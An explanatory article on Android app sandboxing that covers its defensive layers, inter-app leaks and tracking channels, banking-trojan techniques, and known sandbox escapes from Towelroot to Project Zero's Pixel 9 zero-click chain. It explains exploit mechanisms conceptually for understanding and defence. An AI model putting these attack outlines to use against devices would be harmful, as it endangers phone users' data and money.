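A year earlier, Vander Stoep had counted 198 calls on 64-bit ARM that the C library needed, which suggested that Android might remove 73. The filter removed fewer than a quarter of that number, presumably because the device or existing apps relied on most of the rest. The kernel still has to handle the other 254 calls from any app, including ioctl. A filter also protects only the processes that have one, and Google's Pixel 9 was missing a seccomp policy.

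### Shared storage

Apps have always kept some data outside their private folders. Photos, downloads and documents go into shared storage, so that several apps can use them and they remain when Alice removes the app that made them. For years an app with the storage permission could browse most of it, so a flashlight app that obtained the permission for some plausible reason could read scanned passports stored there.

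Android 10 introduced scoped storage, the limit described earlier. To use photos and videos that other apps created, an app has to go through a system service that checks whether the app has permission for that type of media. For documents such as PDFs, Alice picks the file on a system screen, which gives the app access to it.

Developers could postpone scoped storage. An app built for Android 9 or earlier kept the old view of storage by default, and one built for Android 10 could request it in its manifest. Android 11 ended this option. Scoped storage changed how ordinary apps worked more than the other layers did, since file managers and galleries had depended on browsing all shared storage.

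Bayton's comparison of Google's security guides suggests that the main layers have changed little since Android 11. After that release, developers extended the seccomp filter to a new family of processors, according to the change history that OmniROM, a community version of Android, publishes with its copy of Google's code. Android 16's restriction on granting accessibility access during calls does not change the sandbox. Other recent work, including memory tagging, the Rust language and virtual machines, addresses weaknesses in the kernel itself. The layers up to Android 11 therefore probably still describe the sandbox on Android 17.

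### A game tries to open a diary

Suppose the diary app on Alice's tablet was built for a recent version of Android and keeps its entries in a database in its private folder. If a game tries to open that file, the file's permissions and the SELinux policy determine whether it succeeds. The seccomp filter doesn't block the attempt because every app needs the system call that opens files, and scoped storage doesn't apply because the file isn't in shared storage.

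| What has gone wrong | File permissions | SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse | Refuses |
| The diary's developer has opened the folder and file to everyone | Allow | Refuses |
| A bug has left the game running with user ID 0 | Refuse | Refuses |
| The game has taken control of the kernel | No protection | No protection |

In the second case the game's category doesn't match the file's. If the diary app dated from before Android 9, nothing in the table would stop the game, and Alice would be as exposed as Skype's users were in 2011. Recent versions of Zygote may still protect her by hiding the diary's folder from the game.

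In the third row, file permissions stop root only because of SELinux. Root can normally ignore them, but SELinux checks whether a process may use that capability, and the game's label doesn't allow it. The kernel therefore applies the permission bits and refuses access, because user ID 0 doesn't own the file.

No protection in the kernel helps in the last case, because the game can change the rules or read the diary directly from memory. The seccomp filter and the ioctl lists are meant to make that case less likely.

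Hardware can still protect some secrets. Android can keep an app's encryption keys in a part of the processor, or in a separate chip, that the kernel can't read. If the diary app encrypted its database with such a key, an attacker who controlled the kernel couldn't copy the key. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead send data to the hardware and have it use the key on that data. An app can prevent this by requiring Alice to unlock the key with her PIN or press a physical button. Entries already decrypted in the diary app's memory would still be exposed.

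### iOS: one user ID for every app

According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every third-party app runs as the same unprivileged Unix user, "mobile". If Unix's file-owner check were the only one, the game could open the diary on an iPhone, just as it could on Alice's desktop.

iOS instead uses a policy to keep apps apart. When Alice installs an app, it gets a home directory at a random location. IAIK's *iOS Application Security* (2024), a lecture at Graz University of Technology, describes checks throughout the kernel's system calls that pass each request to policy modules, which decide whether to allow it. The sandbox confines each app to its own directory. SELinux works in much the same way on Android.

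On iOS, apps get extra rights through entitlements, which are statements in the app's signed package about what it may do. Altering them breaks the signature. An Android service looks up a permission by the caller's user ID, which wouldn't work on iOS because apps there share the same user ID. Apple also gives entitlements to its own system programs so they can perform one privileged operation without running as root. SELinux serves a similar purpose for Android's root processes.

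Google added a policy to a system that already separated apps by user ID, while Apple relies on its own policy for that separation. An error in Apple's policy could expose one app's files to another, because the apps share a user ID. On Android, file permissions would still protect the files after the same error, unless the developer had loosened them. The kernel carries out the checks in both designs, so an attacker who controls it can get past either.

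## What can one app still learn from another, or do to it, without breaking the sandbox?

The kernel keeps the game out of the diary app's folder, but Android also gives the game ways to contact the diary app, and the diary's developer decides how the app responds. *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (Bhandari, Ben Jaballah and colleagues, 2016) gives two everyday reasons for letting apps contact each other. A browser should be able to open the Google Play app when someone taps a link to the store, and a taxi app can get a location from Google Maps instead of building its own maps.

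Apps usually communicate through intents, which are messages that travel over Binder and name either an action, such as "view this page", or a particular part of another app. Sending an intent needs no special permission, and Android isn't generally required to tell the user that one app has contacted another. An app receives intents from outside only through components that it exports, meaning that it opens them to other apps. Apps are therefore isolated by default, and each developer chooses the exceptions. Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* that SELinux doesn't control what apps send one another through intents and content providers.

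### Apps that act for the wrong caller

The badly written contacts app described earlier, which gave the game Alice's address book, is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of a caller with fewer. Its developer may have exported a component so that their own dialer app could look up phone numbers, and forgotten to check who was calling. Android's contacts service checks only the user ID of the contacts app, which has the permission. Android lets developers require callers to hold a permission, but doesn't make them do so.

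Felt and colleagues described the problem on Android in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011). More than a third of the 872 apps they surveyed had both permissions for sensitive resources and public components, so they were at risk but not proven to leak anything. The researchers then built working attacks on 15 flaws in five of Android's own core apps. Another analysis, cited by Blasco and colleagues, found that four of the 313 most popular apps of 2012 leaked permissions to other apps. Confirmed leaks were uncommon among popular apps, at a little over 1 percent, but a preinstalled app that leaks permissions is on every phone of its model.

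Microsoft reported a more damaging variety in 2024 under the name Dirty Stream. When one app sends a file to another, it also supplies a filename, which can include a path to a different folder. Some receiving apps used the name without checking it, so a hostile sender could make them overwrite their own private files, including files that contained code or settings. File permissions and SELinux categories didn't prevent this because the receiving app was writing to its own files. Microsoft named Xiaomi's file manager, with more than a billion installations, and WPS Office, with more than 500 million, as vulnerable. Both companies fixed their apps.

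Intents can also reach the wrong recipient. *Android Inter-App Communication* (Wang and Wu, 2018) describes a hostile app that registers for an action and receives an intent that another app sends for that action without naming a recipient. The hostile app reads the message and can forward it to the intended app, so the user notices nothing.

Google has tightened the defaults. Apps built for Android 5 or later must name the recipient when they start a background service in another app. Before Android 12, Android by default let other apps use any component that listed the actions it accepted, so developers could expose one without realizing it. Apps built for Android 12 or later must state whether such a component is open to other apps. These rules reduce accidents, but they couldn't have prevented Dirty Stream, because the vulnerable apps accepted files on purpose.

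### Apps that pool their permissions

Wang and Wu also give the standard example of collusion. One app can read contacts but has no internet access, and another has internet access but can't read contacts. If the first passes the contacts to the second, the second can send them off the phone, even though Alice never gave either app both permissions. Both developers have agreed to the exchange, but Alice hasn't. Bhandari and colleagues note that each app may look harmless when a tool examines it alone.

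In 2011, researchers demonstrated Soundcomber, a pair of apps that together stole a user's banking details. To look for real cases, Blasco and colleagues examined 50,174 apps that the security company McAfee collected between 2012 and 2016. They extracted each app's permissions and the channels through which it could send or receive information. They then used a logic program to search for groups of two or three apps that could together take accounts, text messages or contacts off the phone.

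In each of McAfee's categories (malicious, unwanted and clean), at least 70 percent of the apps showed no potential to collude through the resources examined. The rest were only candidates, because the method can't distinguish collusion from ordinary cooperation. In a trial on eleven apps that the researchers had written, it found every colluding group but also flagged eight innocent combinations. The large search also left out shared storage, because up to 40 percent of the apps could read and write it and the tool couldn't identify which files they used. The study therefore gives no reliable estimate of how common collusion was.

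It did turn up one actual case, which Blasco and colleagues believed was the first found outside a laboratory. It involved MoPlus, a library from the Chinese company Baidu that many developers had built into their apps, and that security researchers already knew to be malicious. MoPlus could open a small server on the phone, accept commands from outside, read the phone's location and add contacts. What it could do depended on the permissions of the app that contained it, so the copies on a phone held a kind of election:

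1. Each copy checked its host app's rights, such as access to contacts or a place among the preinstalled apps, and calculated a score.
2. It wrote the score to a file that other apps could read.
3. Each copy read the others' files and sent a start message to the app with the highest score.
4. That app ran the server.

The developers of the host apps didn't need to conspire, or even know about one another. MoPlus chose the app where it could do the most, rather than transferring one app's rights to another as in the contacts example.

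Android has since closed the route that MoPlus used to share its scores. Apps built for Android 7 or later can no longer create preference files that every app can read, and Android 9's per-app SELinux categories would stop other apps from reading such files anyway. Android 11 also stopped apps from freely listing the other apps on the phone. But colluding apps can still exchange intents, because blocking intents between apps would also stop the taxi app from using the map.

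### Channels outside the permission system

Apps can get or share information without going through the interface that Android protects. A side channel lets an app, on its own, obtain protected information without the corresponding check. A covert channel lets two cooperating programs pass information in a way the security system doesn't control.

*50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) looked for both in 88,113 apps from the US Google Play store. The researchers ran each app for ten minutes on an instrumented phone while a program tapped and swiped at random, and recorded the app's network traffic. When an app sent out a location or device identifier that it had no permission to read, they reverse-engineered the app to find where the data came from. They then searched all the apps for the same code.

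| Information | How apps got it without permission | Apps caught doing it | Apps containing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMEI, a number that identifies the phone | A hidden file on shared storage, written by an app that had permission | 13 | 159 |
| The phone's hardware network address | An ioctl call to the kernel | 42 | 12,408 |
| The wifi router's hardware address, which can reveal location | A kernel file that listed nearby network devices, or a question to the router itself | 5 | 355 |
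| Exact location | Location data stored inside photos | 1 | 1 |

The researchers thus observed at most 61 apps circumventing a permission, or about 0.07 percent of those they ran. The counts in the last column are much larger, but they include apps that had the relevant permission and so had nothing to circumvent. Of the 12,408 apps with the code for reading the phone's network address, 748 lacked the permission. The code came from Unity, a widely used game engine.

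The number of apps caught is a minimum, because the random tapping couldn't log in to accounts and the researchers searched for identifiers and location but not for contacts or text messages. The number is also a poor guide to how many people were affected, since some libraries were in very popular apps. Baidu's code for the hidden file was in 153 apps, and the 20 of these that couldn't legitimately read the IMEI had at least 700 million installations in total.

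Intent is harder to establish. Reardon and colleagues accept that the photo service Shutterfly, which read locations from pictures, may not have meant to evade anything. They find an innocent explanation much less plausible when code first requests data through the permission system and then uses another route, as a library from the advertising company OpenX did with the router's address.

Google paid the researchers a reward and made most of its changes in Android 10. That version denied ordinary apps access to the IMEI and the kernel's network files, and removed location data from photos unless the app had a separate permission. Scoped storage, once compulsory, removed the shared folder where the libraries had hidden their files. Reardon and colleagues objected that owners of older phones would get none of this, because Google hadn't issued the fixes as security patches for earlier versions.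 Each change closed a known path to one kind of data, but companies could still track people in other ways.

### Tracking through the phone's own network address

One of these others was already in use when the 2019 study appeared. Computers have a loopback address, also called localhost, through which programs on the same machine can exchange network messages that never leave it. Until recently, any app that passed the kernel's check for creating internet sockets could also listen on a numbered port at this address. A web page open in a browser could then send the app messages.

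In 2025 researchers discovered that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the Russian company Yandex were using this to link people's web browsing to their apps. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Both companies supply website owners with a script that measures visits. Meta's script stores a separate cookie for each site, so the cookie alone doesn't reveal who the visitor is. On Android phones the script also sent the cookie's value to the loopback address, where the Facebook or Instagram app was listening in the background. The app forwarded the value to Meta, which could then match the visit to the account logged in to the app.

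Yandex moved data the opposite way, from app to script. Its script sent a request to a Yandex app, such as Yandex Maps, and the app replied with the phone's advertising identifier and other device numbers. The script then passed these to Yandex's servers.

Clearing cookies, private browsing and VPNs didn't prevent the matching. The researchers also showed with test apps that the channel worked between a work profile and a personal one, which have different device-user numbers and so separate sets of user IDs.

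Vlummens and colleagues loaded the 100,000 most popular websites in April 2025 with a browser that imitated an Android phone. When loaded from the United States, 17,368 sites tried to contact the loopback address through WebRTC, a browser function meant for video calls, and 15,819 did when loaded from the European Union. Meta's script accounted for about 99 percent of these sites in both cases. About 1,300 more sites in each region used ordinary web requests, nearly all to Yandex apps. On more than three quarters of the affected sites, Meta's script sent its message before the visitor had accepted cookies.

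Yandex had been doing this since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. The Yandex apps waited about three days before they started listening, longer than automated tests usually run. Meta sent its messages through WebRTC, where web developers couldn't see them in their normal tools. Testing an app alone, as Reardon and colleagues had done, would also have missed the exchange, which needed a web page.

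Both companies stopped on June 3, 2025, the day the researchers published their findings, before any technical barrier had forced them to. Chrome's engineers had announced in May that they would disable the WebRTC technique that Meta used, and within weeks Meta's script had begun switching to another. Chrome then blocked the ports involved. Since version 142, released in October 2025, it has asked the user before letting a page connect to the loopback address. When Vlummens and colleagues wrote, this prompt covered ordinary web requests, and its protection for WebRTC was still experimental. They found new ways around it, including hiding data in lookups of device names on the local network, but saw no sign that anyone was using them.

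Android 17 introduced a separate permission for the loopback address, which apps can use to communicate with each other. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 17 Beta 1* (2026) reported signs of the permission in the first beta, released in February 2026. Documentation that Android Developers published during the beta says that any app with internet access could previously use the address. Under the new rule, which applies to apps built for Android 17, two apps can communicate through it only if both declare the permission.

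Android grants this permission at installation without asking the user, so two apps from one company can both declare it and keep exchanging data. Web tracking is harder because the browser must declare it too, but browsers have good reasons to do so. For example, some apps have people log in on a web page that returns the result through the loopback address. If browsers keep the permission, their own prompts will again be the main protection.

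The released version may be stricter for some apps. According to VentralDigital's *Inter Profile Sharing*, a page for users of an app that moves data between profiles on one device, Android 17 closed the route by default in June 2026. The page offers a tool for granting the permission again, which suggests that declaring it in the manifest wasn't enough for this app. A separate permission now covers access to other devices on the same network and, according to Android Developers' *Local network permission*, looking up their names, so it probably obstructs one of the new routes that Vlummens and colleagues found.

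### Reading the screen by timing it

Pixnapping, which Alan Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, let an app with no permissions work out what another app was displaying. The hostile app opened the other app with an ordinary intent and placed nearly transparent windows on top. It used these windows to isolate one small area of the screen and had Android blur it. Graphics chips compress images, and some images compress better than others, so the blur took more or less time depending on the color underneath. By timing many of these blurs, the app could reconstruct the picture piece by piece.

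Information about the other app's image leaked through how long a permitted operation took. The app never received the image itself, so neither the kernel nor any service had a request to refuse, and Android's ban on reading other apps' windows was still in force.

The researchers tried to read six-digit login codes from Google Authenticator, which replaces them every 30 seconds. They recovered the complete code in 73 percent of trials on a Pixel 6, 53 percent on a Pixel 7, 29 percent on a Pixel 8 and 53 percent on a Pixel 9. On a Samsung Galaxy S25, the measurements were too noisy for them to recover a code in time. The attack can read only what appears on the screen, so it can't read stored passwords and keys that an app never displays.

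Google's September 2025 patch limited how many windows an app could blur at once. The researchers soon found a way around the limit, and Google announced a second patch for December. Google reported no sign that attackers were using the method. The patches address Android's window system, but the compression happens in the graphics chip, and at the time of publication no chip maker had committed to changing it. A different graphics operation could therefore reopen the problem.

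### Libraries inside the same app

Baidu's hidden file, Unity's network calls and the Yandex apps' listening ports all came from libraries, ready-made code that developers add to their apps. Few developers write their own code for advertising, crash reports or maps. A library from another company runs under the host app's user ID, usually in the same process, and Reardon and colleagues note that it inherits every permission the user grants the app. When Alice lets the weather app use her location for a forecast, an advertising library in that app gets access to it too. The library can also read the app's private files. The kernel can't distinguish the weather company's code from the advertiser's, just as Alice's desktop couldn't distinguish the game from her text editor.

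A library included in several apps can collect more data than any one of them is allowed to access. Wang and Wu call this intra-library collusion. One copy reads Alice's location through the weather app, another reads her contacts through a messaging app, and the library's vendor combines the two on its server. MoPlus needed a file on the phone to coordinate its copies, but here the apps need no contact with each other. Both copies only have to send the server the same identifier.

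Google tried to separate libraries from their host apps with the SDK Runtime, which it announced in 2022 as part of its Privacy Sandbox program. (An SDK, or software development kit, is the package a vendor uses to supply a library.) Advertising libraries would have run in a separate process with a user ID in its own range, 20000–29999. If the weather app was 10123, its advertising libraries would have had the ID 20123. They would have had a fixed set of rights, including internet access, but none of the permissions Alice had given the weather app, and they couldn't have read its memory or files. All of an app's advertising libraries would have shared that one process, so the design would have separated vendors from the app better than from each other.

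Android 14 included the SDK Runtime, but vendors had to rewrite their libraries to use it and would have lost access to data they were used to having. In October 2025 Google announced that it was retiring the SDK Runtime along with most of Privacy Sandbox, citing low adoption. An advertising library therefore still normally runs with its host app's user ID and permissions, and the user's main defense is to deny permissions to the whole app.

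### Acting with the user's permission

Phone fraudsters aren't the only criminals who abuse the accessibility services described earlier. A separate right lets an app draw over others, for instance to show a floating chat window. Banking trojans, malicious apps that steal money from bank accounts, combine these powers, usually in the following way:

1. The user installs what appears to be a useful app, such as a document reader, which later fetches the trojan.
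2. The trojan persuades the user to turn on its accessibility service, for instance by claiming that a feature needs it.
3. It watches which app is open. When a bank's app appears, it displays a false login page on top or records what the user types.
4. It reads the bank's confirmation code from a message or from the screen.
5. It operates the real banking app to make a transfer.

The transfer comes from the bank's own app, under that app's user ID, on a phone the bank already knows. In August 2025 the security company Zscaler reported that one such trojan, Anatsa, targeted customers of more than 831 financial institutions. Its operators had spread it through document readers on Google Play, some with over 50,000 downloads. The number of targets doesn't show how many customers lost money.

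*Cloak and Dagger*, a 2017 study by Fratantonio and colleagues, showed how the right to draw over other apps and the right to use the accessibility service can be combined in an attack. At the time, Android automatically granted the first right to apps installed from Google Play. An app could use it to cover the settings screen with a harmless picture, leaving gaps so that the user's taps turned on the accessibility service underneath. The researchers tried their attacks on 20 people, and none noticed.

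Google has restricted overlays in several steps. Since Android 8, they can't cover critical system windows such as the status bar. Android 12 lets an app hide other apps' overlays while its own sensitive screens are open, and blocks many taps that pass through an overlay into the app below. These changes make the 2017 trick much harder, but a trojan can also show a false login page by opening an ordinary full-screen window at the right moment. Android 10 stopped background apps from opening such windows, but exempted apps with overlay rights or an active accessibility service.

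Google has also made it harder for apps to get access to the accessibility service. Android 13 doesn't let users turn it on for an app downloaded outside a store until they go through an extra settings step. By 2023 the security company ThreatFabric had found criminals selling a program that avoided this restriction by installing trojans the same way an app store installs apps. Android 14 added a setting that lets a bank's app hide parts of its screen from services that don't declare themselves tools for people with disabilities. This works only if the bank uses the setting and someone checks the declarations, which Google does for apps in its store.

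Android 16 restricted accessibility access during calls, and Android 17 restricts access to one-time codes in text messages. According to Android Developers, most apps built for Android 17 no longer get these codes immediately, even if the user has given them permission to read texts. A trojan with accessibility access may still read the code when the message appears on the screen.

The table assumes that the kernel and Android's privileged services are intact and that the apps were built for a recent version of Android.

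| What one app might try | What isolation does | Main reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Read another app's private files or memory directly | Guarantees against it | File permissions, SELinux and separate memory |
| Use another app's user ID in a Binder call | Guarantees against it | The kernel supplies the ID |
| Replace another app's code with an update | Guarantees against it | The update needs the original signer's approval |
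| Identify the phone without permission | Makes it harder | Google closed known routes, but libraries have found others |
| Exchange data with a web page | Makes it harder | Loopback rules and browser prompts, with known gaps |
| Read another app's screen without permission | Makes it harder | Timing can still reveal what Android refuses to hand over |
| Get a careless app to misuse its rights | Does not address it | The receiving app's developer has to check the caller |
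| Pool permissions with a cooperating app | Does not address it | Android lets apps exchange messages |
| Use the host app's permissions from a library | Does not address it | The library shares the host's user ID |
| Operate a banking app through accessibility access | Does not address it | The user granted the access |

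## How have attackers escaped the sandbox?

The Android Open Source Project says that escaping the sandbox on a properly configured device generally requires compromising the Linux kernel, though it adds that the individual protections aren't invulnerable. Many known escapes did go through the kernel, including its drivers. Others left the kernel intact and went through programs it trusts, either those that decide which user ID a process gets or system services that act for apps. Researchers refer to individual flaws by their CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalog of vulnerabilities.

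### Programs that assign user IDs

The kernel enforces user IDs, but other programs assign them. A process that starts as root needs a system call to switch to a less powerful ID, and that call can fail. Some early Android programs didn't check whether it had failed, so they could continue running as root.

RageAgainstTheCage, a 2010 root exploit, used a mistake in the service that lets developers control a phone over a USB cable. The service starts as root and then switches to user ID 2000. Linux limits how many processes one user can run, and at the time it refused the switch if user 2000 had already reached the limit. The service ignored the refusal and kept running as root, so the command line it gave the developer also ran as root. Zimperlich, one of the attacks that Smalley and Craig ran against their version of Android, exploited the same mistake in Zygote.

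Android phones did not yet have an SELinux policy to limit a process that stayed root. Android's programmers added the missing check for whether the change of user ID had succeeded, and Linux changed in 2011 so that reaching the limit on a user's processes no longer blocks that change.

Fourteen years later, a security team at Meta found a different flaw in how Zygote receives commands, CVE-2024-31317. The system server sends Zygote commands as lines of text, one of which gives the new process's user ID. It also passes on the contents of a certain system setting, which it copied without checking for line breaks. Anyone who could change the setting could therefore add lines that Zygote would read as a new command, an attack called command injection. According to Dawn Security Lab's *The Return of Mystique?* (2024), Zygote made no further checks on what it received, and an attacker could run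 code under any app's user ID or the system's own, 1000.

The kernel worked correctly throughout. The new process really had the diary app's user ID, so the kernel let it open the diary. SELinux probably did little to stop this, because Zygote chooses a process's label from details in the same command.

Changing the setting requires permission to write secure settings, which ordinary apps normally can't get. The developer command line and some preinstalled apps have it. Dawn Security Lab therefore thinks a hostile app would in theory need a second vulnerability first, although on some brands of phone ordinary apps seem to have ways to get the permission directly. The injection also became harder in Android 12, because Google had rewritten the code that reads Zygote's commands so that apps would start faster. The new code happened to discard leftover text after each command, but researchers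 later found ways around this.

A flaw like this has an advantage for attackers over one that corrupts memory because it works in much the same way on every phone that runs the faulty code. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2024-31317* (2024), describes the effect as code execution "as any app" and points to Google's June 2024 bulletin for the fix. At about the same time, Meta published a second flaw, CVE-2024-0044, which also let an attacker act under other apps' user IDs, though not the system's. Researchers later found that Google's first fix for it hadn't worked.

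The Dawn Security Lab researcher had earlier found Mystique, another way to get any app's rights. It depended on one line in Android's SELinux policy that let system apps modify the code of installed apps. Google added the line while developing Android 11 to support a helper program, then dropped the program but left the line in the finished release. An attacker who could trick a system app into writing a file of the attacker's choice could therefore replace another app's code. Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2021-0691, in September 2021. Phones with that version of the policy were configured as Google intended and still had the flaw, so a "properly configured" phone is harder to achieve than the phrase suggests.

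### Bugs in the kernel's own code

The kernel keeps a record of each process's user ID, groups, capabilities and SELinux label. File checks and the Binder driver both take the user ID from that record. An attacker who can write to the kernel's memory can edit the record, and every later check will still run as designed but use the false values. If a game changes its user ID to 10123, which belongs to the weather app, the location service will apply the weather app's permissions to the game's messages. On a shared tablet the attacker can also get into Bob's apps, because all users of the device share one kernel.

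Attackers can edit the record without running new code inside the kernel. They more often aim to read and write the kernel's memory at will, according to *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025) by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own.

In June 2014, the programmer George Hotz released Towelroot, an app that let people root phones such as Samsung's Galaxy S5 by pressing a button. It used a bug in futexes, the mechanism by which a program's threads wait for one another (CVE-2014-3153). The kernel failed to reject an invalid combination of requests and kept a reference to a record that no longer existed. An attacker could put other data where the record had been and take control of the kernel's memory. Most people who ran Towelroot did so willingly on their own phones, but it worked from an ordinary app, and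 ransomware used it two years later. A seccomp filter can't simply block futexes, because almost every multithreaded program needs them.

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) had been in Linux since 2007 when researchers reported it in October 2016. It is named after copy-on-write, a way of saving memory in which processes share one copy of a file and the kernel makes a private copy when one of them tries to change it. Because of a race condition, a process could sometimes change the shared copy instead, so an app could alter a system program that it had permission only to read. File permissions and SELinux didn't prevent this because they were checked only for reading the file. If the altered program normally ran as root, the attacker's code did too, but SELinux still restricted it to what that program was allowed to do, so attackers needed further steps to control the whole phone.

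The Binder driver has also had such a bug. In October 2019 Project Zero disclosed CVE-2019-2215, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. The driver freed a record about a thread while another part of the kernel still referred to it. Project Zero had evidence that attackers were already using the bug, and said the exploit was allegedly the work of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments.

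Android can block apps from using debugfs but not Binder, because even an isolated process needs Binder to communicate with the rest of its app. An attacker who had taken over the process that displays a web page could therefore exploit the Binder bug CVE-2019-2215 without needing a separate bug to escape the browser's sandbox.

Some general kernel code exists only because of the sandbox. Android's xt_qtaguid module, which counts each user ID's network traffic, contained a use-after-free bug for ten years. Jin and Neal (2021) recount in *The Art of Exploiting UAF by Ret2bpf in Android Kernel* that an outside researcher pointed out three faulty lines to Google but supplied no working attack, and believed that a processor feature on some 64-bit phones made the bug impossible to exploit. Jin and Neal, who worked on Google's Android security team, tested that belief, and their talk explains how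 an exploit can work.

### Drivers

A driver runs inside the kernel, so a mistake in it gives an attacker the same power as a mistake in futexes. Unlike the rest of the kernel, drivers come from the companies that make the hardware. Jenkins (2024), a Project Zero researcher, points out that Android phones contain hardware from many companies and that a bug in one company's driver can endanger a large share of all phones. Researchers and attackers had already given graphics drivers a good deal of attention, so Jenkins looked at drivers for other parts of the chip, which fewer people had checked.

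Graphics drivers are open to every app, and they are also complicated. The graphics chip reads and writes memory by itself, and the driver has to keep track of which memory belongs to which app while the chip is using it.

In 2022, Man Yue Mo, a researcher at GitHub, reported a flaw in the driver for Arm's Mali graphics chips (CVE-2022-38181). When a phone ran short of memory, the driver could release a block of an app's graphics memory but keep a reference to it. His exploit started in an ordinary app on Google's Pixel 6, took control of the kernel, gained root and switched off SELinux. Apps need the driver to work, so the SELinux policy and the seccomp filter didn't stop the exploit from reaching it.

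### Privileged services

Some of Android's most privileged code runs outside the kernel, in services that apps routinely message. An attacker may take over such a service by corrupting its memory or get it to do something it shouldn't.

Meta's headsets run a version of Android with an added service, VR Runtime, which has more rights than any app. In 2021, Meta's engineers reviewed the service's code and found several memory bugs that any installed app could trigger (Meta, 2023). They exploited one from an app with no special rights and got their own code running inside the service. The vulnerability never reached customers. It was in a component that Meta had added, which Google's own reviews of Android wouldn't normally cover.

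Services can also be confused deputies, like the contacts app that gave away Alice's address book. Oversecured's *Disclosure of 7 Android and Google Pixel Vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that let an attacker open components of other apps on the system's behalf. Oversecured, the company that found the flaws, says attackers had already used this one. Another flaw revealed the user's location through the preinstalled camera app, and a third gave full access to Bluetooth because of faulty permission checks.

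Horn (2018), also of Project Zero, attacked a locked phone through a USB device, without installing an app. A system component trusted text it read from the device, and that text led it to the wrong place in the phone's file system. Horn then used a second bug to get from Zygote to init, which runs as root. He notes that code with enough privileges on a locked phone can read the user's data and leave a backdoor.

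The most recent case is CVE-2025-48595, which Google patched in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Google fixes actively exploited Android vulnerability (CVE-2025-48595)* (2026) places the bug in the Framework, the functions and system services that apps call directly. It is an integer overflow, in which a sum too large for the space reserved for it wraps around to a small number. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the bug affects Android 14 to 16 and that an attacker who can already run code on the phone can exploit it without further privileges or any action by the user.

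Google said that the bug "may be under limited, targeted exploitation". The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 2, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026). Google didn't disclose who found the bug, who exploited it or how, according to CyberInsider's *Android June 2026 update patches actively exploited zero day* (2026). The attackers may have used it alone or as one step toward reaching the kernel.

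Google's claim therefore describes the usual route well, but it leaves out the programs that user IDs depend on. An attacker who controls the system server could presumably ask Zygote for a process with the diary app's ID, and the kernel would enforce that ID as usual. CVE-2024-31317 let attackers do much the same without controlling the system server. The claim is close to true if "properly configured" means that the system server, Zygote, the SELinux policy and the manufacturer's own services contain no serious mistakes, but few phones would meet that condition. The kernel remains the more valuable target, because SELinux still restricts an attacker who has taken over only a service.

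### The Pixel 9: from an audio message to the kernel

Project Zero built the best-documented recent escape itself and published it in January 2026. The attack needed only two bugs to get from an incoming message to the kernel of a Pixel 9. It was zero-click, meaning the phone's owner didn't have to open, tap or install anything. Project Zero built it in response to some manufacturers and researchers who had doubted that attackers could turn bugs in media decoders into complete attacks on a modern Android phone.

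The Google Messages app transcribes audio messages so that people can read and search them. To do this, the phone decodes the audio as soon as it arrives, so anyone who can send the phone a message can choose what the decoder processes. Google Project Zero found that attackers could reach every audio decoder on the phone this way. One of them, made by Dolby, handled formats used mostly for films and television. Android phones can't record in those formats, so hardly any genuine message would have needed that decoder.

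The Dolby decoder sets aside memory for certain extra data based on a size given in each audio file. If that size is enormous, the calculation overflows, and the decoder reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it (CVE-2025-54957). By controlling what was written past the end and where, the researchers eventually got the decoder's process to run their own code.

The layers that were supposed to prevent this each had some effect, as Google Project Zero (2026) describes:

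- Address randomization, which loads a program's parts at unpredictable places in memory, was the greatest obstacle. The exploit had to guess, and it succeeded about once in 255 attempts. But the decoder restarted about three seconds after each crash, and an attacker could keep sending messages. At that rate 255 attempts would take about 13 minutes.
- SELinux blocked several standard ways of running new code, and the researcher needed colleagues' help to get around it. The team regards this as largely a one-time cost, since an attacker can reuse the same workarounds in other exploits.
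- A seccomp filter for media processes exists in Android's published code, and Samsung's Galaxy S24 enforces it. Google had somehow left it out of the Pixel 9. The filter would have blocked a system call that the exploit used to put its code in place.

The attack would have been possible even with the filter, because decoding video requires all the system calls that the second half of the chain used. In its final post on the chain, Project Zero estimated that the missing filter saved an attacker at least a person-month of work. Its first post had estimated a few weeks or more.

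On the Macs and iPhones the team tested, the same decoder had an extra check that stops the program from writing outside a block of memory. The team hadn't managed to exploit the bug there.

#### From the decoder to the kernel

At this point the attacker controlled one confined process, which couldn't read Alice's diary or her messages. But the process could reach a driver for BigWave, the part of the Pixel 9's chip that speeds up the decoding of AV1 video. The Dolby audio decoder didn't need that driver. It ran in its own process, but that process had the same SELinux label as software that did need the video hardware, and SELinux grants access by label. excors (2026), in *Sandboxing?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, points out that decoders can't all be limited to reading the media file, because some of them have to use the hardware. A separate label for the audio decoder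 would presumably have closed this route. Project Zero also concluded that Android could reduce the rights of its media processes.

Jenkins found three bugs in the BigWave driver within hours. The one he used, CVE-2025-36934, is another use-after-free. When a process gives the driver a job, a separate kernel thread carries it out while the driver waits up to 16 seconds for the result. If the queue is long enough, the driver can give up waiting just as the thread begins the job. If the process then closes its connection, the driver discards the job's record while the thread is still using it. Google Project Zero (2026) explains how an attacker could fill the discarded record with data that made the thread write 2,144 bytes to an address the attacker chose. Android's lists of allowed ioctl commands couldn't have prevented this, because video decoding depends on the command that submits jobs.

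To use such a write, an attacker has to know where things are in the kernel's memory. Kernel address randomization is supposed to hide this by moving the kernel to a new address each time the phone starts. The Pixel does this, but its kernel also keeps a second view of all the phone's memory, which always starts at the same address on phones with Arm processors. The Pixel's startup software also loads the kernel into the same part of physical memory every time. An attacker can therefore work out where the kernel's data appears in the second view, and the kernel allows writing there.

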